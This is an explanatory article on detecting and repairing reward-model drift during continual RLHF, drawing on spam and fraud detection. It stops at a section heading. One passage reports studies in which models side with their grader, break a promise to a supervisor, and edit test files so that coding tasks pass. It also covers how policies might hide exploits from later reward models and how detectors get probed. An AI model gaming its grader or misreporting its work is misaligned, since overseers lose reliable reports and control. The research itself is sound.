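# Monitoring and refreshing reward models during continual post-training

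## Reward models, repeated training rounds and kinds of drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, which researchers call the policy, then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. RLHF uses a reward model because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, while people find it fairly easy to pick the better of two. Lambert gives this as the basic reason for the method in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF.

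A reward model loses accuracy with use because it learns from a particular set of answers, prompts and human judges, and all three change as a lab keeps training and releasing models. Banks, email providers and social networks have long run classifiers under similar conditions. Their engineers monitor statistics for drift, audit labels, retrain on a schedule, test each new model against the one in use, and release it in stages. Whether these practices suit a reward model depends on how it fails, which depends on how RLHF works.

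### One round of RLHF

The round starts with a language model already trained on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides the rest of the round into three steps: collecting preferences, training the reward model, and training the policy.

To collect preferences, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt and a rater picks the better one. Many of these choices are close. *Llama 2* (2023) reports reward model accuracy by how strongly raters preferred their pick. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those where they saw a negligible difference or felt unsure. The average was 63.2%, so accuracy this low can be normal for a reward model.

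The reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number. To get from numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(q, a) is the score of answer a to prompt q, then

P(a preferred to b | q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(q, a) − r(q, b)]))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would not change any prediction, and scores for different prompts have no common zero.

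*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of Meta's social chat model. To find hard prompts, the team picked those with the lowest average score. Longer conversations scored lower whatever their difficulty, and role-play and romantic prompts were over-represented by a factor of four. Monitoring a reward model by its average score has the same problem.

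In the last step the policy writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that score well. If this goes on too long the result is overoptimisation: training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means a better answer. Developers hold the policy back by subtracting a penalty from each score:

reward = r(q, a) − β · log[π(a | q) / π_ref(a | q)]

Here π(a | q) is the probability that the policy gives answer a to question q, π_ref(a | q) is that probability under a reference model, usually the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is about 2.3β. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. *Off-Policy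 Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model was trained. The reward model's scores are less trustworthy for other kinds of answer.

### Repeating the round

The penalty slows the policy's movement but does not stop it. By the end of a round, the policy no longer writes quite like the model whose answers the raters compared, and the reward model is scoring a kind of text that was not in its training data. The *Llama 2* team warned that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as a result. It collected comparisons in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning it gathered fresh ones on answers from its latest models. A year earlier, Anthropic's researchers had described a similar routine, called "iterated online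 RLHF", in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected comparisons on answers from their best policy, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies. A lab that continues this process after release is doing continual RLHF.

Training rounds can be long or very short. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, where the starting model writes all the answers that raters compare, from periodic and online versions. The periodic version trains a new reward model and a new policy after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 choices, while the online version adjusts both models after every batch. Combined with a rule for choosing the most informative pairs, the online version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with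 200,000, which gives labs a reason to shorten their rounds.

In Wolf and colleagues' algorithm, the policy from one round generates the answer pairs used to train the next reward model, so raters see only the range of answers that policy produces. Habits the policy has dropped no longer appear in the new pairs, and if it shows a habit in every answer, both answers in each pair have it, so the rater's choice gives little evidence of whether the habit is good. The Anthropic team raised a related worry that RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would limit the variety of the data it helps to collect.

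### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Writers on changing data use their terms loosely. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), for example, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Work on reward models needs a narrower definition, because the remedy depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

Let x be a prompt together with two answers, and let y be the answer that the rater prefers. P(x) describes how often each such comparison comes up. P(y | x) describes how raters judge a given comparison when it does. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives formal definitions that carry over directly:

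- Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. New comparisons come up, but raters would judge any particular one as they did before.
- Label shift, which that paper calls prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. The standard picture is a mailbox in which spam becomes more common but looks no different.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). Raters shown the same prompt and the same two answers now choose differently.

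Label shift hardly arises with preference pairs. Nie and colleagues randomly place the better answer first or second when they train their pairwise model, which keeps P(y) at one half. Label shift can matter for the auxiliary models that some labs train to predict a thumbs-up, because the overall share of positive labels can change.

The other two can happen together. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls covariate drift "pure" only when P(y | x) does not change. If P(y | x) also changes, a single event can count as more than one kind of drift.

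Under pure covariate shift, the old labels remain true, but too few of them concern the comparisons that now matter. Ackermann and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model on its old pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. The weight is a ratio of two probabilities. Both contain the raters' preference P(y | x), which cancels because covariate shift assumes it hasn't changed. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, their full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels. Reweighting explains only part of the improvement. In a separate single-run comparison, just moving the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy accounted for about eight of the twelve points gained.

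Reweighting old pairs cannot correct for concept drift, because some of the old labels are now wrong. Much of the experimental evidence on repeated RLHF comes from setups where concept drift cannot occur. In their main experiments, Wolf et al., Asghari et al. and Ackermann et al. all replace human raters with a larger reward model that stays fixed.

### Four sources of change

Covariate shift and concept drift describe what has changed. To fix the reward model, an engineer also needs to know where the change came from, and four sources are common.

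Drift can come from changes in what the policy writes. Suppose a reward model has learned from one-paragraph answers and the policy now writes two pages. The raters' preferences haven't changed, so this is covariate shift. Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy setting with a single prompt and "answers" that are points on a plane. Their small reward model ranked points well near the centre, where its training data lay. As the policy moved outwards, the ranking got worse, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell. More data from the centre would not have fixed this, because a model too simple to capture the raters' preferences everywhere will fit them best where its data are.

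Changes in the prompts also cause covariate shift. Meta added image generation to its chat characters in the ninth version of the model, and users began asking for pictures. An older reward model had not been trained to judge these requests. Changes in the prompts are not always separate from changes in the policy, because in a chat product the prompt includes the conversation so far, and the policy wrote half of it. Nie and colleagues found that the policy copies the style of earlier turns. Even after they stripped all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, the average number of emojis per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

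Preference labels can change because the raters or their guidelines change. Nie and colleagues revised their questions to annotators over time in response to online feedback, new features and failures they had noticed. If new guidelines penalize formulaic replies, a warm but formulaic answer that used to win its comparison will lose it. This is concept drift, because the label has changed for an identical pair. Concept drift can also happen without any rater changing their mind, because P(y | x) is an average over whoever is doing the rating. A lab that switches to a vendor with a different workforce can shift that average overnight.

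Changes to the data pipeline can cause drift. Nie and colleagues filter their pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model does not learn to reward these surface features. Tightening such a filter changes P(x) in the training data, a covariate shift that the lab itself causes. A filter that acts on the labels can change P(y | x) as well. In one experiment, the team had three annotators judge every pair. A baseline model scored 59.0% when the label came from one annotator chosen at random, and 66.8% on the pairs where all three agreed. A lab that switched from the first test set to the second would see a gain of about eight points without any change to the model. By the formal definition, this switch mixes two kinds of shift, because dropping the disputed pairs changes P(x) and replacing single opinions with unanimous ones changes P(y | x) as recorded.

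Real records mix all four kinds of drift. Nie and colleagues tested reward models on successive batches of preference data. Their September 2024 model scored 72.5% on the September batch, then 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the October, November and December batches. On pairs from live conversations between annotators and the model, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is chance level. The whole drop came with the first new batch, and accuracy did not keep falling afterwards. A slow change in preferences would more likely have caused a gradual decline.

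In the same results, the December model, trained on everything collected by then, scored 74.2% on the September batch, slightly better than the September model had. If raters had reversed their judgement on similar pairs, the newer data should have lowered that score. Covariate shift therefore looks like the main cause, and the team credits its decision to keep the guidelines nearly constant. But the September batch was scored against its original labels, so ruling out concept drift would require the December raters to label the September pairs.

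### When a phrase wears out

Some cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality had scored answers with such creatures higher than answers without them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be charming, but that the habit became hard to miss over several model generations. The company eventually removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data.

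A rater might like the goblin in January and be sick of goblins by June, purely because the policy has produced so many. At first, only the policy's output changed, which suggests covariate shift. But the rater now gives the same pair of answers the opposite label, which is the definition of concept drift.

One can write the difficulty down. Let h stand for how often the rater has lately met the phrase. Then at time t

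P_t(y | x) = Σ_h P(y | x, h) · P_t(h | x)

The first factor, the rater's reaction given a certain amount of exposure, may be stable, but the second changes with the policy. A reward model that took h as an input would face only covariate shift. An ordinary reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers but not what the rater read last week, so the correct label for the same input has changed. This is concept drift caused by the policy. Repairing the reward model requires new labels; reweighting old pairs is not enough. The new labels may also become outdated, since a rater who stops seeing goblins may come to enjoy an occasional one again.

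How often this happens is uncertain. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that training on human feedback contributes to the overuse of certain words, because Meta's Llama model uses nearly all of them more after such training than before. Juzek and Ward (2024) report in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that participants in an online study seemed wary of abstracts that opened with "delve", but describe the experiment as inconclusive. Neither study tracked whether the same raters came to dislike a word they had once liked.

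In Meta's records, emoji use jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions of its chat model, and the twelfth did badly with users. The team then adjusted its data and annotation guidelines to reduce emojis. The lab itself thus changed the standard its raters were told to apply. Meta also routinely asks annotators whether a reply is "templated", meaning that it repeats a pattern found across several replies or conversations. Annotators can't fully judge this from a single pair of replies.

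The kind of drift and its cause are separate matters. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call drift exogenous when it comes from outside the deployed model and endogenous when the model's own outputs cause it. They note that endogenous drift can be covariate shift or a change in P(y | x). Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already described recommendation systems that change their users' preferences and therefore their own future inputs. Ordinary drift detectors can signal that the data have changed but, as Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, they cannot determine whether the model or the outside world was responsible.

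A bank can also cause drift, since charging a risky applicant more interest makes default more likely, but it doesn't write its applicants' histories. A lab has more direct control because it trains the policy that writes the answers, instructs the raters, sets the filters and decides when to launch a feature that will change what users ask. It can date most of these changes exactly and could postpone or reverse many of them, which a spam filter's operator can't do with changes in spammers' behavior. The lab can also cause new drift when it corrects the last one. Which of the tools built for deployed classifiers still work when the operator causes the drift?

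## Adversarial drift in spam and fraud, and in a policy under training

When a spam filter blocks one kind of message, spammers write another. This is adversarial drift, which is change caused by something that adapts to the classifier's decisions. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) starts from the fact that fraudsters adapt to Amazon's past decisions about which orders to pass. A policy in training also adapts to the scores it has received, so defences against spam and fraud might seem applicable to it.

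### The adversarial cycle at Facebook

In 2011 three Facebook engineers described the system that protected the site from phishing, spam and fake accounts. It made 25 billion checks a day. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, divide the contest between attacker and defender into four phases:

- **Attack** lasts from the first malicious message until the defender notices.
- **Detect** lasts from then until the defender responds. Engineers train a model or extend a list of known threats, then load it into the live classifiers.
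- **Defence** lasts for as long as the response works and the attacker has not noticed it.
- **Mutate** begins when the attacker notices and looks for a way round. It ends with a new attack.

The attacker controls the first two phases, even though the defender does the detecting, because until the defender has a response in place, little holds the attacker back except its own resources and the site's rate limits. The defender controls the other two. Each side tries to lengthen its own phases and shorten the other's. Facebook aimed to make attacks unprofitable.

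One phishing attack shows why the first two phases matter so much. The attacker first used a small set of accounts to send links to a fake page designed to steal passwords. Some recipients entered their passwords there, and the attacker used their accounts to send more links. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially, and it later sent thousands of messages an hour. The system detected it in hour 8 and responded at once. Volume fell as Facebook returned the stolen accounts to their owners.

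When an attack grows this fast, deploying a rough filter now can be better than deploying a more accurate one later. Stein and colleagues prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. At that rate, the attack grows by about a fifth during each hour spent improving the model. The training data also become less relevant as the attack mutates.

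The engineers also chose features by how much it would cost an attacker to change them. Some early phishing messages had predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter, so the attackers disguised the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports, signs of unusual text disguise, and the internet addresses from which the messages came. New wording costs nothing, but to get new addresses the attackers had to use proxy networks and botnets, which are collections of hijacked computers. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), the slides for a talk that year, describes domains and URLs as cheap and text as even cheaper.

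Features that are hard for attackers to change only delay them. Attackers did acquire botnets, and malware on a victim's computer sends from the victim's own address. Facebook therefore also tried to hide its responses. An attacker using a suspected phishing account could still see the messages sent from it, but the intended victims could not, so the attacker had no obvious sign that anything had changed.

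All this comes from the people who built the system, and they report no controlled test of any single tactic. Approximate text matching worked well against chain letters, even though these sometimes reached between 1% and 5% of all communication on the site within minutes. The engineers say it worked because chain letters, unlike phishing, are not adversarial in the strong sense.

### Why ordinary drift detectors miss attacks

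*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three traits that separate adversarial drift from benign drift: only the malicious cases change, how they change depends on the classifier the defender has deployed, and the change is always aimed at making that classifier fail.

The last two traits can defeat an otherwise effective drift detector. The two researchers had earlier built one that counts the cases in the region where the classifier is unsure. If that count jumps, something relevant has probably changed, and the detector can pick this up without any labels. But an attacker who has probed the classifier can avoid that region and send only cases the classifier will confidently accept.

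Their remedy is to keep some useful features out of the classifier that attackers can probe. Suppose legitimate cases have two features, both equal to 1, and malicious cases have both equal to 0. If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can learn by probing to submit (1, 1), which looks exactly like a legitimate case. If it uses only the first, (1, 0) and (1, 1) both pass, so probing can't reveal that the second feature matters. The defender trains a hidden model on the second feature. When the two models disagree more often than usual, the defender pays for labels to check for drift.

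Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets. On the phishing-website dataset, a classifier that never retrained averaged 68.9% accuracy over a stream with a single attack. The uncertainty-based detector missed the attack and scored 68.5%. The hidden-model method reached 91.3% with labels for 2.5% of cases, close to the 93.8% of a method that received every label immediately. They then ran five rounds of attack and retraining. The uncertainty-based detector missed all five attacks on two datasets and raised only two alarms on each of the others. The version of the hidden-model method that divided the features again after each attack caught all five on every dataset, with 5% of cases labelled.

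The attackers were simulated, and the legitimate traffic never changed. Dividing the features again also exposes some that were previously hidden. The researchers warn that an attacker who remembers earlier rounds could piece the hidden features together, but they knew of no documented case of this.

A lab could keep a second reward model out of policy training and look for answers that the two models score very differently. Keeping them from making the same mistakes would be harder than in a security system, which can give one model the face and another the fingerprint. Two reward models usually read the same text and may learn from the same raters. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents a method that uses an ensemble of reward models to find bad answers with high scores, but it can miss those that every model overrates.

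### What a fraudster can change

Fraudsters work under tighter limits than many laboratory attacks assume. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) gives an example of an attack that fools a classifier by shifting a transaction's principal components, which are statistical mixtures of the original data, by about 2.2 each while barely changing its time and amount. A fraudster can choose when to buy something and how much to spend, but can't directly change the principal components.

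More realistic work distinguishes the features an attacker can change from those it can't. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lists repayment amounts, transaction frequency, device details and self-reported income as features attackers can often manipulate, and treats date of birth and account age as fixed. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) also treat credit-bureau records and a platform's internal risk scores as out of attackers' reach.

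How a tester handles these limits can greatly change the result. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on loan records, in which, for example, the monthly instalment has to match the terms of the loan. When they let the attack break such rules and discarded the invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack followed the rules from the start and changed only the fields open to an attacker, the average was 2,832.3. The first test made the classifier look almost invulnerable because it simulated an unskilled attacker. On a set of online transactions, following the rules again produced more workable attacks, but restricting which fields the attacker could change brought the number back down.

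Real fraudsters also have difficulty learning how a detector works. In their 2023 review, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues point out that every attempt needs a stolen or cloned card. Many of the detector's features summarise the past use of a card or payment terminal, which the thief usually can't see. An accepted payment is not a clear success either, since investigators may still block the card later, and the bank may have updated its model in the meantime.

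Two years later, some of the same researchers built an attacker that learns under such conditions. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, write a transaction as

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

where x_c contains the features the attacker controls, x_k those it knows but can't change, and x_u those it can't see. The attacker sees x_k, chooses x_c, and earns a reward of 1 if the transaction passes. It learns by proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm also widely used in RLHF, where the task has the same form.

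On simulated transactions, this attacker averaged a 75% success rate over 4,000 attempts against a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) when it controlled every feature. Hiding the features based on customer and terminal history cut the rate to 28%. Against a neural network, the attacker succeeded 89% of the time with full control and 97% with the same features hidden. The detector stayed fixed, so the experiment tests how the attacker searches but not how it responds to retraining.

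The payments company Ant International has tried to reconstruct how real fraudsters respond. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) treat fraud as a series of choices about card, device, amount and waiting time, each made after the result of the last payment. Their model records, for example, whether someone switches cards but keeps the same device after a rejection. They use real records to infer a policy that behaves like the fraudsters, then generate new fraud with it to train the detector. Their method worked better than other ways of generating synthetic fraud, and an evaluation in the live payment system also supported it.

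A language model policy has far more freedom than any of these attackers. In the notation of *FRAUD-RLA*, its whole answer belongs to x_c and the prompt to x_k, while x_u is empty unless the lab gives the reward model information that the policy doesn't receive. Apart from any such information, the reward model's input is all text, which is the easiest item on Stein's list to change.

### Does a policy search for blind spots?

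The case for treating a policy as a spammer rests on four premises:

1. The policy searches for blind spots, meaning poor answers that the reward model scores highly.
2. After the lab updates the reward model, the policy adapts.
3. The policy's exploits show up in the data the lab collects.
4. Fresh labels on those data close the blind spots.

If all four are true, a lab should run its reward model much as Facebook ran its filters, with fast detection and frequent retraining.

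Reward models have blind spots. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour overlong answers regardless of quality. Language models acting as judges have even given answers high scores because someone appended the word "Solution" or a single colon.

Reinforcement learning will find some of these without anything resembling intent, because it reinforces whatever scores well. The KL penalty limits this, and one can work out by how much. A policy that fully maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

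π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(q, a) / β)

Suppose one kind of bad answer scores one point more than every other answer, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of that bad answer rise by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference model gives it once in 100,000 answers, the trained policy gives it about 18% of the time. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the example shows how training can make a very rare flaw common.

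The policy also gets much better feedback than a spammer. A fraudster learns only whether a payment went through, and risks losing a card with each attempt. The policy gets a numerical score for every answer, which takes only some computing time. A lab can't defend itself by concealing its decisions, as Facebook did, because the policy needs the scores to learn. It can conceal a reward model only by leaving it out of training.

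The policy is a worse attacker than a spammer in one respect. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has written it, whereas a spammer can invent one by thinking about how the filter works. The first premise holds if "search" means trial and error on a very large scale.

### Does it adapt after each update?

An ordinary policy adapts to a new reward model only by training on its scores, and it can do so without detecting that the lab has changed anything. Some old tricks stop earning high scores, others start to, and the policy's behavior shifts over the following training steps.

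Nor does it plan for the next change. In round k, training maximises the expected score under the current reward model, r_k, minus the KL penalty. An opponent that planned ahead would maximise something more like

E[r_k] + γ · E[r_(k+1)] + γ² · E[r_(k+2)] + …

where γ sets how much later rounds count. The next reward model learns from labels on the policy's present answers, so such an opponent might hold back its best exploit to keep it out of the labelled data. The usual objective has no terms for future reward models and gives the policy no reason to wait.

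Human attackers hold back when it benefits them. Stein and colleagues found that attackers used stolen accounts much more carefully than fake ones, because stolen accounts came with established trust and were worth more. A policy in ordinary training uses an exploit that raises its reward as often as the penalty allows, which should make the exploit easier to spot. A lab could accidentally make exploits harder to spot if it kept whichever policies did best over several reward model refreshes, because it would then also be selecting for success against future reward models.

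Unlike the policy described above, recent models may have some idea of what is scoring them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training teaches models to side with the grader, the process that scores their outputs. This is hard to tell from behaviour, because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

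The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented memos, news articles and similar documents, about 20 million tokens per copy. In one copy's documents the grader preferred, say, single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. If R is how often a copy uses single quotes, the basic measure is

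R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the team applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

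They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority generally.

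In the most striking test, which concerned honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

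Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied versions of two open models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The second premise is stronger for a policy like the late o3 version. That model received no rewards from the documents, yet its behaviour changed with what it believed the grader would reward. Such a policy could adapt to a new reward model before receiving any score from it, perhaps because its training data included the lab's revised guidelines. It could also work out an exploit rather than find one by chance. If the lab's new standard is good, this fast adaptation helps, but the good behaviour may last only while the policy believes the standard applies.

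How often this happens in continual RLHF is unclear. The upward trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it was weaker on some of them. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, not a reward model trained on people's preferences. Højmark and colleagues stress that siding with the grader depends on context, and suggest that a chat model might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and others in which models trained on documents about reward models' preferences began to act on those preferences.

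None of the tests let a model sacrifice reward now to face a more lenient grader later. The study's definition covers both models that want approval for its own sake and models that seek it for some further end, such as avoiding modification, and its measurement can't distinguish between them. These results make it easier to imagine a model planning across refreshes, but they don't demonstrate it.

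### Do exploits show up in the data?

The lab has a clear advantage over Facebook because it can store every answer the policy writes in training, together with its score. Facebook had to rely partly on users' reports, which attackers also tried to manipulate. Once training has made an exploit common, the lab's records should contain it, probably many times. For example, OpenAI could trace the spread of references to goblins by counting how often a word appeared.

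Someone still has to recognise the exploit. Spam stands out partly because most messages come from honest people who aren't reacting to the filter. In RLHF, the same policy produces the good and bad answers, and they change together. The lab has no stable baseline unless it keeps one, for example by regularly sampling answers to the same prompts from an old version of the policy.

A model's written reasoning can help, as in the promise-breaking test, where the late version often stated its choice explicitly. But the reasoning is an incomplete record. Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 versions on evaluations designed to reveal the behaviour. The models discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

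Training logs also show only how the policy behaves while it is being scored. This matters little for an ordinary policy, but if a policy behaves differently when the context suggests that nobody is grading it, its worst answers may never appear in the logs. The lab would then also need samples from real use.

### Do fresh labels close them?

In fraud and spam detection, retraining on fresh labels usually works for a while. It fails when the attacker imitates legitimate cases so well that the existing features can no longer separate the two. Sethi and Kantardzic call this data nullification, a term from earlier security research. The only remedy is to find new features.

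There is some direct evidence that adding exploits to a reward model's training data helps. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trains an attacker to find poor answers that get high scores, then adds them to the training data. RLHF became more stable and produced better policies, but the method used about three times the usual compute.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for policies built on small Llama models. Policies trained with hardened reward models tended to stay closer to their starting point, as measured by KL divergence per token. The most heavily hardened reward model did worse than the original on held-out preference data, yet the policies trained with it did better. A lab that chose reward models only by accuracy on ordinary comparisons might have rejected it.

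Labels help only if the rater can see what is wrong. The victim of a phishing attack eventually finds out about the fraud, but a rater may never notice that a confident answer contains a false claim. If raters prefer the false answer, retraining the reward model on fresh labels reinforces the error.

In such cases, Facebook's preference for features that are hard to fake suggests a better remedy than more labels. The lab can give the reward model evidence that the policy can't produce just by writing, such as the result of running a program or checking a quotation against its source. This evidence is hard to fake only if the policy can't tamper with it. Redwood's models could edit their own tests, so they could fake a pass as easily as they could write any other text.

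### An opponent the lab can stop

While Facebook's engineers prepared a response, the phishing attack kept growing. A lab that finds an exploit can halt training, so the policy gets no better at using the exploit while the lab works on a fix. If the policy has not been released, the delay also exposes no users, and the lab has much less reason to choose a rough fix today over a better one tomorrow. It can spend the extra day collecting better labels. A released policy keeps answering users during the delay, so a lab that trains continuously on live traffic is closer to Facebook's position.

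A lab can also restore the policy it had before an exploit appeared, whereas a phisher who has discovered that a filter can't read images will not forget it. The lab can train copies of that policy against the old and new reward models and compare what they learn to exploit. Ant International had to infer its opponents' policies from payment records, but a lab has the policy itself and can train as many copies as its compute budget allows.

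Resetting the policy without repairing the reward model achieves little, because the same reward model will tend to reward the same exploit again. A reset also discards more training when the problem has built up slowly. In the o3 run, returning to the version with the 16-point gap would have discarded all later capability training.

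## Labels that arrive late and only for selected cases

A lab that suspects its reward model has gone wrong needs correct labels for recent answers before it can repair the model or decide whether to reset the policy. These labels are usually scarce, and there is a delay, called verification latency, between a model's decision and the arrival of its true label. The few labels that arrive quickly tend to cover unusual cases, which creates selection bias because the labelled cases differ systematically from those the model has to judge. Card fraud teams deal with both verification latency and selection bias every day.

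### How a bank learns which payments were fraudulent

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, studies more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. A classifier gives each authorised payment a probability of fraud. Investigators then phone the holders of the riskiest cards and label the recent payments on those cards as fraudulent or genuine. In the study, the investigators could check about 100 cards a day.

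The bank has to wait for labels on all other payments. Some cardholders notice a charge they did not make and dispute it. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, the bank treats it as genuine. The researchers assumed a delay of 7 days for these labels in most of their experiments and 15 days in others.

The bank therefore has recent labels only for the cases its classifier picked, and older labels for all cases. It can't easily fix this by asking investigators to check random payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that investigators would ignore these requests, because each one leaves a riskier card unchecked.

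The researchers trained one classifier only on the investigators' labels from the past 15 days, and another only on eight days of delayed labels, the newest of them a week old. The system then averaged the two fraud probabilities. For comparison, the researchers trained a single classifier on both kinds of label, and an ideal one that had the correct label for every payment in the past week, information no real bank could have.

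They used two main measures. Alert precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen genuine payment, so guessing would score 0.5. On the payments from 2014–2015 the results were:

| Labels used for training | Alert precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers, averaged | 0.77 | 0.94 |
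| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Every payment of the past week (ideal) | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Both kinds of label, pooled | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The classifier trained on investigators' labels came second on alert precision and last on AUC. It trained on suspicious cards, so it had to learn to separate fraud from genuine payments that look like fraud, and the top of the ranking is full of such cases. It ranked most other payments badly because they look nothing like its training data, and this lowered its AUC.

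Fresh labels explain only part of its success with alerts. The ideal classifier also had the past week's labels, including those for the risky payments, yet its alert precision was ten points lower. Ordinary payments made up nearly all of its training data. Pooling the two kinds of label causes the same problem, because the delayed labels greatly outnumber the investigators' labels.

Freshness did help, since the ideal classifier beat the one trained on delayed labels by six points of alert precision. This suggests that fraud patterns changed within a week or two. To confirm this, the researchers compared a classifier they never retrained with one they updated daily on delayed labels. They write that the static classifier did better and conclude that the data contain concept drift. They seem to have swapped the two classifiers in that sentence, since a better result for the static one would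 not be evidence of drift. In their results with a 15-day delay, the updated classifier did better. On the 2013 payments, 24% of the cards it flagged were fraudulent, compared with 20% for the static one. In 2014–2015 the figures were 24% and 23%.

Daily retraining on two-week-old labels gained one to four points. Adding a separate classifier for the investigators' labels raised the share to 38% in both datasets.

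### Why reweighting did not help

The standard remedy for selection bias is importance weighting, which gives more influence to the kinds of case that the labelled data under-represent. If s = 1 means that a payment received a label from the investigators, each labelled payment gets the weight

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

where x is the payment's features and y is whether it was fraudulent. Suppose a highly suspicious payment has a 90% chance of a label and an ordinary one has a 0.1% chance. The ordinary payment then counts 900 times as much in training.

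When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied these weights to the investigators' labels, alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68 on the 2014–2015 payments and from 0.73 to 0.59 on the 2013 payments, and AUC also fell. The weighted version used a different implementation of the random forest, which may account for some of the loss. The researchers' explanation is that payments more likely to be fraudulent are also more likely to be labelled, so the weights reduce the influence of the payments most useful for training a classifier to recognise fraud.

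They then repeated the experiment with labels for randomly selected payments above €500. Here the chance of a label depended on the payment's amount, not on whether it was fraudulent, and importance weighting worked. Ackermann and colleagues rely on a similar condition, the one that defines covariate shift, when they reweight old preference pairs.

### Many cheap labels and a few careful ones

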